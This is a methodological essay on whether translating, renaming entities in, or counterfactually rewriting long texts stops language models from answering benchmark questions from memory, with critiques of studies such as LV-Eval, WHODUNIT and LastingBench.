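The direction of the translation probably matters too. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes how translating a question into English can produce a plausible but wrong answer if the model holds the fact only in another language. Translating a little-known Chinese novel into English may therefore reduce recall more than translating *Alice* into Chinese, because English writing about the Chinese novel is scarce.

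### Memorised sentences can resurface from a changed source

Translating a text may not stop a model from recalling it word for word if the model has memorised the text in the language in which it answers. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with FLORES-200, a translation benchmark that contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. The study compared Bloomz, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers had trained it on FLORES, with a clean model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reportedly had not been trained on it. Both models translated 997 sentences between all pairs of 15 languages. The researchers scored the translations by BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

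Bloomz scored 87.6 on FLORES when translating from English into Tamil, but only 0.1 and 0.8 on two other sets of sentences. It evidently can't translate into Tamil. When it is given an English sentence from FLORES, it writes out the Tamil version it has memorised.

Tan and colleagues then checked whether Bloomz needed the exact source sentence. In one test, Llama translated the Portuguese versions into Vietnamese, and Bloomz translated the results into Tamil. Bloomz still scored 79.4. When Llama instead paraphrased the original Vietnamese, the score was 62.2, even though the paraphrases were much closer to the original wording. Overlap with the original is therefore a poor guide to whether a rewritten sentence will trigger recall. Some of Llama's translations into less common languages were close to gibberish, and Bloomz still scored between 20 and 60 on several sets of them. The researchers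 read the bad translations and found that names and numbers had often survived.

The researchers therefore tested entity replacement on about 640 sentences in six widely used languages. A third model, Aya Expanse 8B, generated substitutes for names, dates, numbers and similar details. The researchers replaced either one or all of these items in each sentence and compared the output with the original reference translation. Replacing one item lowered Bloomz's scores by 5 to 10 points, and replacing all of them lowered the scores by 10 to 20.

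Tan and colleagues see this consistent drop in Bloomz's scores as a promising way to detect memorisation. But Llama's scores also fell, by about 5 points when one name was replaced and about 10 when all were. The reference translation still contains the old names, so a model loses points for correctly translating the new ones. Only the part of Bloomz's drop that exceeds Llama's can count as lost recall, and that is at most about 10 points. The ranking of the language pairs also stayed much the same, which Tan and colleagues take as confirmation that Bloomz was still relying mainly on memorised translations.

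In a last experiment, Llama was trained on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. It was then tested on pairs without English, such as French to Tamil, which it had not been trained on. BLEU rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points, but a separate measure of whether the meaning was right fell for nearly all of them. The model had therefore become better at reproducing the reference translations but worse at translating.

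FLORES consists of single sentences, and both models are small. A model may also memorise a novel that a developer scraped once from the web much less thoroughly than a benchmark used deliberately for training. Still, the results suggest a risk for builders who use a language model as the translator. Asked to translate *Alice* into Spanish, the model may write out stretches of a published Spanish edition that it has memorised. Having it translate a Spanish edition back into English could be worse, since the output might contain Lewis Carroll's own sentences. The new version would then do little to stop another model that had memorised the original from recalling it.

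No one seems to have measured how often a new translation of a novel repeats passages from a published one. A benchmark builder can check by comparing the new translation with the published ones and looking for long identical runs of words. Srivastava and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing languages in which no published translation existed.

### What translation costs

The most serious drawback of translation is that models read less well in some languages than in others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested this with 150 articles from the Jehovah's Witnesses' online library, which human translators had translated into many languages. Five models read each article in English and in 17 other languages and answered questions about it. The questions, reference answers and responses were always in English, so only the article's language changed.

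On the harder questions, the average score for word overlap with the reference answer was 0.456 when the article was in English. Across the 16 target languages, most of which have little text online, the average was 0.078 lower, a drop of about 17%. The score fell by about 13% even in Portuguese, which has plenty of text online. The drop was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources, though Swahili scored higher than Portuguese.

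Lost recall is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after the models' training data ended, which the models had probably never seen. This suggests that translation makes a text harder even when there is nothing to recall. Performance may drop by more than 17% on a fully translated benchmark, because the model must also understand the question and write its answer in the new language.

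The earlier formula, S = r + (1 − r)c, shows why this is a problem. A builder who sees only the score after translation cannot tell whether the model is recalling less or reading less well. In the earlier example, the model recalls 40% of the answers and reads the rest with 50% success, so it scores 70%. If translation leaves its reading intact but preserves only 62 to 79% of its recall, as the ECLeKTic slopes would suggest, its score falls to between 62 and 66%. If translation instead leaves its recall intact but lowers its reading success by 17%, from 50 to 41.5%, its score falls to 65%.

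Translation errors add to the difficulty, and even careful human translators make them. Bajpai and colleagues had to use a corrected version of MGSM, a set of only 250 maths problems in each language, because mistakes in the original translations had distorted comparisons between languages. Long texts are more prone to errors. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reports that language models tend to leave parts of long passages untranslated or cut them short, so it translates sentence by sentence. That keeps the text complete, but a model that sees one sentence at a time may lack the context to identify who "she" is and may spell a name differently in each chapter. Errors can also give an advantage to models that recall the original. If a translator drops the one sentence that says where Clara hid the ring, the question about it can't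 be answered from the translation, but a model that remembers the English novel can still answer it.

The translated answers may also stop matching the text. If the translator renders Gull Island as 海鸥岛 in the novel but 鸥岛 in the reference answer, an exact-match program will mark a correct answer wrong. Even years can cause mismatches. Bajpai and colleagues attribute disagreements between their matching program and their model judges in East Asian languages to answer formats. Using a fixed list of translated names for the novel, questions and answers prevents many of these errors.

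A target language with a different script and plenty of text online, such as Chinese or Japanese for an English novel, looks more promising than a rare language. Few models have seen much text in rare languages, but models also read them worst, and GPT-4o still recognised most of OWL's passages in them. On ECLeKTic, models transferred facts less easily between languages with different scripts, and da Silva and Eicher found no clear link between script and loss of comprehension. However, they tested only three target languages in non-Latin scripts, and nobody appears to have compared target languages on the same novels while measuring both recall and comprehension.

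## Does replacing names, places and times stop recall?

Characters' names were the best clue to the books in OWL, and translation largely preserves them. Entity replacement removes that clue but keeps the language and the plot. If Clara Whitmore is renamed Helen Marsh, a model that has memorized what Clara did can use that memory only if it works out that Helen is Clara.

### How to replace the entities in a text

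The builder has to list every form in which the text mentions each entity, including full name, surname, nickname and title. After a program makes the replacements, a person reads the result to look for conflicts.

A plain find-and-replace breaks many things that a list of names does not show. Suppose a novel contains this passage:

*Grace Bell, born in 1870, was forty-two in 1912, when she took the ferry from Dover to Calais. Her brother called her Gracie, the crew called her Miss Bell, and everybody made the joke about being saved by the Bell.*

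The builder writes four rules:

- Grace → Martin
- Bell → Hale
- 1870 → 1850
- Dover → Leeds

The passage now reads:

*Martin Hale, born in 1850, was forty-two in 1912, when she took the ferry from Leeds to Calais. Her brother called her Gracie, the crew called her Miss Hale, and everybody made the joke about being saved by the Hale.*

The nickname survived because the program looked for the whole word "Grace". The leftover nickname confuses an honest reader and gives a model that knows the novel a good clue. "Martin" clashes with "she", "her" and "Miss". Another woman's name would have avoided this. Otherwise the builder must change every pronoun that refers to Grace and leave those that refer to other women, which a list of rules cannot do.

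The dates are no longer consistent either. Someone born in 1850 was about sixty-two in 1912, so the text now supports two answers to a question about the passenger's age. Moving every date by the same number of years keeps the intervals right but can conflict with history. If the voyage moves back to 1892, for example, nobody on board can mention the *Titanic*. Leeds is a real city far from the sea, so no ferry leaves from it. An invented port would cause fewer problems. The pun is lost, so the builder should drop any question that depends on it.

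Published work contains similar mistakes. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) renamed characters in television scripts, films and novels. Their list for *The Count of Monte Cristo* gives the priest Faria two names, Fanli and Fangli, depending on whether the text calls him a priest. It also changes "The Count" to Nüxia and "Monte Cristo" to Mingxia, although both are parts of one man's title. The same man also goes by Dantès and Abbé Busoni, and those names do need separate substitutes because the plot depends on other characters not knowing that they belong to him. A builder therefore has to know the plot before deciding which names belong together.

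### Renaming the main characters or rewriting the questions' key words

In *∞Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced only prominent entities, such as the names of main characters, with unrelated ones to make what they call "fake novels". They did the annotation themselves and made the same changes in the questions, answers and reference summaries. The 683 English test items share one set of renamed novels.

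They left some novels unchanged because language models could not identify them, as the books were either brand-new or little known. That is a sensible use of source recognition, but they do not report repeating the check after renaming the others, and they do not compare scores on the original and renamed novels.

The renaming may not have been enough. The novels came from SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, which publish study guides, so detailed accounts of their plots were probably in the training data too. One sample question asks what colour dress a character wore when she met another for the second time, and renaming both women does not change the answer. The reference summaries also came from the web, so a model that recognises a novel may have learned its reference summary with the original names.

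Researchers still use these novels. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores on ∞Bench's multiple-choice questions for a new way of handling very long inputs. A modified version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 66.8, while the original model with a standard extension of its context window scored 34.5. Recall is unlikely to explain this gap, since both versions started with the same weights and therefore the same memory of the novels. Recall could matter much more when comparing models from different developers.

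*LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) mostly takes questions from existing datasets and hides the relevant documents among unrelated ones, up to a total of 256,000 words. Annotators chose key words and phrases to replace based on each question, rather than a list of characters, and wrote a substitute for each. They made these replacements in the question, the answer and the whole text, then reread the text and revised the replacements until they found no more conflicts.

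The annotators wrote 1,924 rules for six datasets. One English dataset of 101 questions took 476, or almost five per question. They were told to replace as many words as possible, but not with synonyms, and to choose words without synonyms to replace where they could, because it is hard to catch every synonym of a word in a long text. A rewritten statement could contradict common knowledge as long as the text stayed consistent about the answer.

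The English rules took two people two days, or about 180 rules per person per day. The Chinese rules took five people three days, or about 80 per person per day. At the English rates, covering ∞Bench's 580 English questions with written or multiple-choice answers would take roughly 2,700 rules and 15 working days for one person. This estimate excludes the time needed to reread the novels, which average more than 180,000 tokens in these two tasks. LV-Eval's annotators had shorter documents, which probably explains why their procedure could be so much more thorough.

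### What replacing key words did to the scores

Yuan and colleagues tested the replacement on 124 questions whose answers require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran three small open-weight models from 2023 with and without the text, before and after the replacement. An answer scores zero if it contains too few of the key words that annotators marked in the reference answer. Other answers score from 0 to 100 based on their overlap with the reference, ignoring common words such as "the". The table gives the results without text and with 16,000 words of text.

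| | No text, original | No text, replaced | With text, original | With text, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.52 | 2.43 | 6.48 | 4.10 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 12.24 | 4.96 | 28.48 | 21.32 |
| Yi 6B | 16.11 | 6.06 | 30.71 | 23.84 |

ChatGLM3 and Yi lost about 60% of their closed-book scores after the replacement, and their scores with the text fell by about 7 points each. The formula S = r + (1 − r)c, where S is the score with the text, r the closed-book score and c the reading success, can be used to estimate roughly how much of that drop came from lost recall. Reading success went from about 0.19 to 0.17 for ChatGLM3 and from 0.17 to 0.19 for Yi. Lost recall alone could therefore explain nearly all of the drop, and the replacement seems to have made the texts hardly any harder to read. XL²Bench offers no such evidence for its renamed novels.

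The calculation is not robust, though, because the scores measure overlap rather than the share of correct answers, and Yi did not always use memorized content when it was given the text. It scored 10.43 with 64,000 words of the original text, less than the 16.11 it scored with no text.

A closed-book test also makes replacement look more effective than it is. If Clara Whitmore has been renamed Helen Marsh, the question "Where did Helen Marsh hide the ring?" gives a model nothing to connect with the original character. A model that is also given the rewritten novel can recognize the story from the island, the lighthouse, the hidden ring and several hundred pages of familiar events.

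Another part of LV-Eval shows the loss of recall more clearly. The researchers hid one fact at 200 different positions in long stretches of English books and asked the same question about it each time. LongChat-7B has a context window of 32,000 tokens, so in texts of 256,000 words it could have received the fact at most about one time in eight. It still scored 85.75, so it must have known or guessed the answer. After the annotators replaced three key terms, its score fell to 7.00.

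The altered fact was no harder to read than the original. In texts of 16,000 words, which fitted into its context window, ChatGLM3 scored 100 both before and after the replacement. In the Chinese version of this test, its score fell from 58 to 8.5 at 256,000 characters, as one would expect if it had been answering from memory, but oddly rose from 63 to 92 at 16,000 characters. Yuan and colleagues write that replacement lowered accuracy in this test, and they don't discuss the rise.

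The results were also mixed on two datasets without closed-book scores. With 16,000 words of text, replacement lowered ChatGLM3's score from 41.46 to 33.54 in English but left it unchanged in Chinese, at about 45. Yuan and colleagues had already removed from both datasets the questions that people could answer from common knowledge, so there may have been less recall for replacement to stop.

LV-Eval's method works well when a model has memorized a fact that fits into one sentence, because the annotators can change most of the words that express it. A novel contains many more details that can trigger recall of the same memorized material.

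### Guessing who is speaking

Jiang and Ferraro tried three kinds of replacement for characters' names: placeholders such as "Speaker A", other names from the same culture (Phoebe became Susan), and names from a different culture (Phoebe became Xiaomei).

They first asked three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, to name the sources of 200 passages from 11 television series, 9 films and 20 novels. The passages averaged 312 words. The models did well on the original passages. Replacing names with ones from a different culture reduced recognition the most in all three models.

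Part of this effect may come from misdirection. A scene from *Friends* full of Chinese names may lead a model to Chinese television, much as the Yoruba passages in OWL led models to a Nigerian novel. If so, the model still has *Friends* memorized, and a longer text with more clues might let it recall the show.

Jiang and Ferraro then measured how renaming changed models' scores on six existing tests of character understanding. The table gives each model's scores on the original and renamed versions. Summaries are scored by word overlap, and the other tests by accuracy or similar measures.

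| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the speaker (television) | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Link mentions of the same character (films) | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answer questions about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summarise an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Find mentions of the criminal (*CSI*) | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
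| Identify a personality trait (novels) | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

All 18 scores fell, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o lost 46 points on guessing the speaker but only 6 on FriendsQA, a set of questions about *Friends*. The model has to copy each FriendsQA answer from the dialogue it is given, so knowing the series helps little. On PERSONET, the trait test, two models' scores fell slightly and Llama's fell a lot. All PERSONET scores are even whole numbers, which suggests that Jiang and Ferraro used only about 50 questions, in which case a 4-point drop would be two questions.

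In the speaker test, the model reads scripts with the speakers' names removed and has to work out which character says each line. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop to lost word-for-word memory. But people who have watched *Friends* can often tell that a sarcastic line is Chandler's because they know what he is like, even if they don't remember the scene. If Chandler is renamed Jingjing, they can't use that knowledge until they work out who Jingjing is.

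Renaming the characters therefore changes the task, because the model must now tell strangers apart instead of identifying which of several familiar people is talking. Jiang and Ferraro tried to compensate by adding short character descriptions written by GPT-4, but these hardly changed the scores. The descriptions are rather general. Monica's begins "Responsible, caring, and organized", which would fit many people. The 46-point drop therefore combines the effects of lost memory of the scripts, lost knowledge of the characters and a harder task, and the experiment can't separate them.

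The *CSI* results raise the same problem. Jiang and Ferraro renamed only main characters, and those they list for this series are investigators, such as Grissom and Catherine. The criminals are mostly guest characters who appear in one episode, so their names should have stayed the same. Yet all three models became much worse at finding mentions of the criminal. The new names may have stopped the models from recognising the episodes. It is just as likely that the original names had helped them rule out investigators such as Grissom as suspects, which a replacement name such as Jingbo could not do. Viewers use such background knowledge all the time, and a test of story understanding need not exclude it.

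The new names may also have caused problems. Jiang and Ferraro write that they kept each character's gender, but their list of replacements for *Friends* matches one they label elsewhere as gender-swapped. In it, Monica becomes Bojing and Joey becomes Cuixia. When GPT-4 described the renamed characters, it took Bojing for a man. If Jiang and Ferraro used the same list for the scores in the table, the models were given names that contradicted the pronouns.

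### Did people find the renamed versions harder?

To check that renaming had not made the questions harder, Jiang and Ferraro had three people answer 100 multiple-choice items, first with the original names and then with the new ones. In the main text they report that nobody's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, but the appendix lists changes of +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2 points. None of these figures is possible if each person answered all 100 items once per version, because accuracy would then change by a whole number of points.

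The only participant who knew the series had the biggest drop, 7.2 points. This would make sense if knowing the characters helps people too, but with one person and 100 items it could easily be chance. All three participants saw the original version first, so they may have remembered their answers when the same items came back with new names, which would hide any added difficulty. Nobody judged an item unsolvable after the renaming, and in a separate check the participants found no reference answers that had become wrong or ambiguous. This suggests that the questions still had answers, but it doesn't show that the speaker test stayed equally hard for a reader who had relied on knowing the characters.

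Jiang and Ferraro also told the models to identify speakers from relationships, events and personality and not to retrieve the lines from memory. This instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from about 78% to 70% on the original scripts but made almost no difference on the renamed ones (31.5% against 32.0%). It lowered the other two models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points on the original scripts and by 3 to 4 on the renamed ones. Renaming may have left less recall for the instruction to suppress, but scores near 30% also have less room to fall.

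### Mystery stories with exchanged and famous names

Whole stories give a model much more to recognise than single scenes do. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini can name the culprit in mystery novels and short stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, Agatha Christie and others. The stories are out of copyright and much discussed online, so Gupta assumed the models already knew most of the culprits. Each story comes in its original form and in four renamed versions. One swaps the names of all characters, and the other three use names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood and Bollywood.

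Gupta's abstract is inconsistent with the results section. In the abstract, Gupta writes that accuracy falls with certain substitutions, particularly widely recognised names. In the results section, accuracy is highest on the original stories, drops noticeably when all names are swapped, and is higher again with the *Harry Potter* and celebrity names. The results section is probably more reliable, because it goes through the versions one by one and the published stories suggest a reason for the pattern.

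The published data suggest that "swap" means reusing names from within the story rather than bringing in new ones. In the swapped version of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the culprit's name is Garcia Theophilus. Both words come from the original, where Beryl Garcia is the maiden name of the culprit's wife and Theophilus Johnson is a hotel guest. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov becomes Mihail Schiller, and Dostoevsky's characters mention the German poet Schiller. The program apparently split the names in each book into separate words and recombined them.

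Swapping names can make a remembered name point to an innocent character. A model that answers "Stapleton" for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* is wrong in any renamed version. In the *Harry Potter* version, it could notice that nobody in the text has that name, but in the swapped version, an innocent character may be called Stapleton. That version also renames Sherlock Holmes to Vandeleur Hindhead. The culprit once used Vandeleur as a false name, so a model that relied on its memory of the book could accuse Holmes.

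If models still recalled the culprits, swapping names should lower their accuracy more than using famous names, and Gupta's results section reports that it does. But swapping also makes the stories harder to follow in places, and Gupta did not try it on stories the models could not have known.

The published stories also show how poorly a program can replace the names in a book when nobody checks the result. In the *Harry Potter* version of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, Sherlock Holmes is called "Platform Beasts". The murderer in *A Study in Scarlet* is "Dungbomb Secrets". Names like these can hardly test whether a model's ideas about famous people mislead it, because they don't belong to anyone famous. The Hollywood names also combine words from different people's names, such as "Dehaan Reynolds". In all the renamed versions of *A Study in Scarlet*, the first chapter's heading still contains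 the surname Holmes.

A worse problem is that the renamed *Hound of the Baskervilles* still begins with its real title and Conan Doyle's name. *Crime and Punishment* also keeps its title, though its author is renamed Parasha Prokofitch. If Gupta gave the models the stories in this form, the models could identify them without recognising anything from the plot or style.

Overall, GPT-4-turbo named the culprit correctly 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%. If these averages give each of the five versions equal weight, GPT-4-turbo must have got at least 79% right on the renamed stories, even if it made no mistakes on the originals. It may have read the solution, which a mystery usually spells out near the end, or recognised the plot, remembered who did it and looked up that person's new name. We cannot tell which from the scores without a closed-book test or a set of mysteries unknown to the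 model.

### What still gives the book away

Replacing an entity changes only the sentences that contain it. The first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, one of the most famous in English fiction, is about single men and their need for a wife. It names nobody, so a renamed edition would keep it. The *Dataset Card for WHODUNIT*, a preview of Gupta's data, shows a Hollywood version of "The Adventure of the Empty House" in which the program changed the characters but not the year or the city. The story still opens "in the spring of the year 1894", with all London interested in a crime.

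The names of minor characters can also reveal a text's source. Jiang and Ferraro left all the secondary names in place, though they note that these can outnumber the main ones by dozens to one in their tasks. In one of their example scenes, from *The Big Bang Theory*, renaming the four speakers would still leave a mention of Chewbacca slippers and a line about "Koothrappali and his dog". The name "Koothrappali" probably identifies the series as well as "Sheldon" does.

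Even if every name were replaced, the plot would remain. In Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze", someone has apparently murdered a racehorse trainer, and Holmes reveals that the killer is the horse. (Gupta lists the trainer as the culprit, so answering that the horse killed him would count as wrong.) Probably few other stories have this plot, so a model might recognize it even with the names changed. In OWL, one model could usually identify *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without any character names, even in new translations.

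New names offer limited protection once a model has recognised the book. Suppose a model is asked whom the second Bennet daughter marries in a renamed *Pride and Prejudice*. It needs only the new name of the rich, proud man who insults her at a ball, which it can find in one early chapter without reading the rest of the novel. To explain why the marriage was delayed, it may not need any of the new names. Entity replacement protects a question best when the answer is itself a replaced name and the text gives the model no easy way to match the old characters with the new.

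A builder can test how recognisable a renamed novel still is by repeating ∞Bench's identification test on the finished text, giving several strong models long extracts without the title page and asking them to name the book. If they succeed, the builder can change the clues mentioned in their answers too. The test should use the strongest models available, because all the renaming experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model that can recognise more books may need fewer clues.

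## What happens when the rewrite makes the remembered answer wrong?

If a rewrite only changes Clara Whitmore's name, her ring is still in the lighthouse, so a model that recognises the story can still answer from memory. Counterfactual rewriting changes the fact that determines the answer. For example, Clara keeps her name but hides the ring in the chapel. The reference answer becomes "in the chapel", and a model that relies on memory gets the question wrong.

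Wrong answers also help show why a model failed. A model that answers "in the lighthouse" has probably used its memory of the original, while one that answers "in the boathouse" has made some other mistake. A lower score after translation or renaming doesn't distinguish between these errors.

### Germany becomes Taiwan

The method comes from research on question-answering systems that look up a passage and read the answer from it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied what such a system does when the passage contradicts its training. For questions whose answer was a name, date or number, they used a program to replace the answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First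 World War, the model still answered Germany.

They looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its new answers into the old one, the substitute and anything else. From the first two shares they computed a memorization ratio:

M = p(old) / (p(old) + p(substitute))

If a model gives the old answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, M is 20/70, or about 29%. On questions from the training set, M rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data cut M from 29.5% to 2.6%.

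The answers in the "anything else" group are a reason not to attribute every lost point to lost recall. In one variation, the program replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Both names counted as correct, yet the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Longpre and colleagues also tested a model that can only copy words from the passage. On altered versions of questions it had answered correctly before, it almost never gave the old answer but still got at least 15% wrong. The edits also made some passages harder for people. Human graders picked out the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the altered ones.

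### How LastingBench rewrites a benchmark

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a procedure for repairing old long-text benchmarks and applied it to four question sets. Questions in 2WikiMQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, while each MultiFieldQA question is about a single document.

The procedure first looks for questions that a model may be answering from memory. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, answers each question without the text, a paraphrase of the question with the text, and a version of the question with the opposite meaning. The procedure marks the question as leaked if the model answers correctly without the text, gets the paraphrase wrong, or still gives the original answer to the reversed question.

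The program then searches for the passage that decides the answer. A reasoning model first answers the paraphrased question step by step, quoting the sentences it uses. The program combines the question, answer and reasoning into one search query and retrieves the most similar pieces of the text. If the model can't answer from those pieces alone, the program starts the search again.

A language model then generates a false answer and rewrites the decisive sentences to support it. The model is prompted to make the answer "plausible but intentionally misleading" and to change only what the new answer requires. The program produces several versions, selects one by perplexity and puts it back in the text.

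Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. *Rethinking Perplexity* gives the usual definition, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the tokens in a text lower probabilities.

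Fang and colleagues score each rewritten passage C′ by how much it changes the perplexity of the question q:

CPPL = PPL(q) − PPL(q | C′)

They select the version with the highest CPPL because they take a higher value to mean a stronger contradiction of the model's knowledge. But such a contradiction should make the question more surprising to the model, and the formula seems to favor versions that make it less surprising. For example, if the question has a perplexity of 30 on its own, 12 after version A and 20 after version B, the scores are 18 and 10, so the program picks A.

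The formula would make sense if it applied to the new answer. A high score would then mean that the model gave this answer a low probability without the passage and a high probability with it. The paper describes PPL(q) as the perplexity of the question "answered without context", which may reflect that intention. LastingBench's released helper file, *util.py*, retrieves and compares sentences but doesn't calculate perplexity. The README lists *main_gpu.py* as the script for finding and rewriting evidence, so anyone who reuses the method should check the formula's sign there.

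### What the detector counts as leakage

Many models could answer some questions without the text. GPT-4o's closed-book scores were 0.35 on 2WikiMQA, 0.41 on HotpotQA and 0.27 on MuSiQue. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.24, 0.26 and 0.09. Some of these correct answers must be guesses, because 2WikiMQA and HotpotQA include questions that compare two things, such as which of two films came out first. Fang and colleagues call these scores exact match, but their program probably accepts any output that contains the reference answer. Their measure must be looser than exact match, because an answer that matches exactly also gets full marks for word overlap, so a model's exact-match score can't exceed its average overlap score. On 2WikiMQA with the text, Phi-4 has 0.63 for exact match and 0.23 for overlap.

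The detector marked far more questions than these scores suggest. Fang and colleagues rewrote 81% of 2WikiMQA, 71% of HotpotQA, 61% of MuSiQue and 77% of MultiFieldQA. Much of the excess may come from the paraphrase test. Fang and colleagues describe it as catching questions that the model answers correctly in the original wording but gets wrong after paraphrasing. But the printed algorithm leaves out the first condition, so it marks every question that the model gets wrong after paraphrasing, including those the model could never answer.

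DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the detecting model, correctly answered 57% of the original MuSiQue questions and 36% of the MultiFieldQA questions when given the text. A detector that did equally well on the paraphrases would mark the other 43% and 64% as leaked, even if it remembered none of the answers.

Paraphrasing the questions also raised some scores and lowered others. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.50, which Fang and colleagues see as a sign that it had relied on memory. But Phi-4 rose from 0.63 to 0.80, Claude 3 Haiku rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and GPT-4o stayed at 0.72. Memorisation doesn't easily explain the rises. A simpler explanation is that some paraphrases were clearer than the original questions and others were worse. One of LastingBench's released detection scripts, *question_rephrase_answer_vllm.py*, passes GPT-4o's paraphrases to the model without checking that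 they kept the original meaning.

The closed-book scores do not support Fang and colleagues' further conclusion, drawn from the Qwen3 results, that newer models leak much more than their predecessors. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-32B and the older Qwen2.5-32B both scored 0.28 without the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Compared to What?* that researchers can't attribute a changed answer to the factor they meant to change until they know how often harmless edits change answers too.

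The reversed questions seem to measure careful reading more than memory. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o had the highest closed-book score, yet it repeated the original answer to only 18% of the reversed questions, compared with 40% for Claude 3 Haiku. Some reversals may also have the same answer as the original. If the program changes "Where did Clara hide the ring?" to "Where did Clara find the ring?" and the novel doesn't include that detail, a hasty reader will still give the original answer, the lighthouse.

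### How much of the drop was recall?

When the models had the text, most scores were lower on the rewritten sets than on the originals. The table gives exact-match scores before and after rewriting for six of the eleven models.

| | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
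| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| Phi-4 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.28 |

We can use the closed-book scores to estimate roughly how much of the drop came from lost recall. In the formula S = r + (1 − r)c, GPT-4o's HotpotQA score of 0.69 and closed-book score of 0.41 give a reading success c of 0.47. If the rewrite made recall useless and left reading as easy as before, GPT-4o should score about 0.47, and it scored 0.45. For the nine models with closed-book scores, the average on HotpotQA fell from 0.64 to 0.41, while the same calculation predicts 0.47. Lost recall could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the average drop, if the models recalled their correct closed-book answers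 and did not guess them.

The results were similar on MuSiQue. The four models with the highest closed-book scores there (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick) lost between 5 and 16 points. None of the other five lost more than 2, and three of those five gained, perhaps because the new sentences stated the answer more plainly than the old ones.

The explanation does not fit the 2WikiMQA results. The formula predicts that Qwen3-8B's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.77, but it fell to 0.57. For Phi-4, the formula predicts 0.43, but the model scored 0.60. Something other than recall must have affected these scores.

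Fang and colleagues also compared their counterfactual rewrites of HotpotQA with simpler ones, in which the language model made up a random alternative answer and changed the evidence to fit. Ten models averaged 0.60 on the original, 0.45 after random rewriting and 0.41 after counterfactual rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, scoring 0.42 after random rewriting and 0.48 after counterfactual rewriting. They conclude that counterfactual rewriting resists cheating better.

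That conclusion doesn't follow, because a random false answer makes the remembered answer just as wrong as a carefully chosen one does, so both versions should stop recall from earning points. The extra drop may simply mean that deliberately misleading text is harder to read. If the perplexity score works as Fang and colleagues describe it, the program also picks the version least predictable to the model, which is probably one of the harder ones. Knowing how often models gave the old answer under each kind of rewrite would help settle this, but Fang and colleagues report only scores against the new answers.

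Facts that the rewrite missed may add to the difficulty. The program rewrites only the passages it retrieved, so another article in the same test may still contain the old answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the text and a model's memory from contradictions within the text. A partly rewritten test can contain both, so a model that gives the old answer may have read it in an unchanged passage rather than remembered it.

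### Good reasons to distrust a text

A model that gives the old answer has not necessarily seen the test, even when every trace of that answer is gone from the text. It could have learned from any history book that the United States fought Germany in the First World War. If a rewrite put "Taiwan" in that sentence, an attentive reader would suspect a mistake, and a model that does the same is using sound general knowledge. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this for their nonsensical replacements. When a word or name replaced a number or date, their model kept the old answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. One of LastingBench's illustrations also makes an implausible replacement, changing Dubai to Mars.

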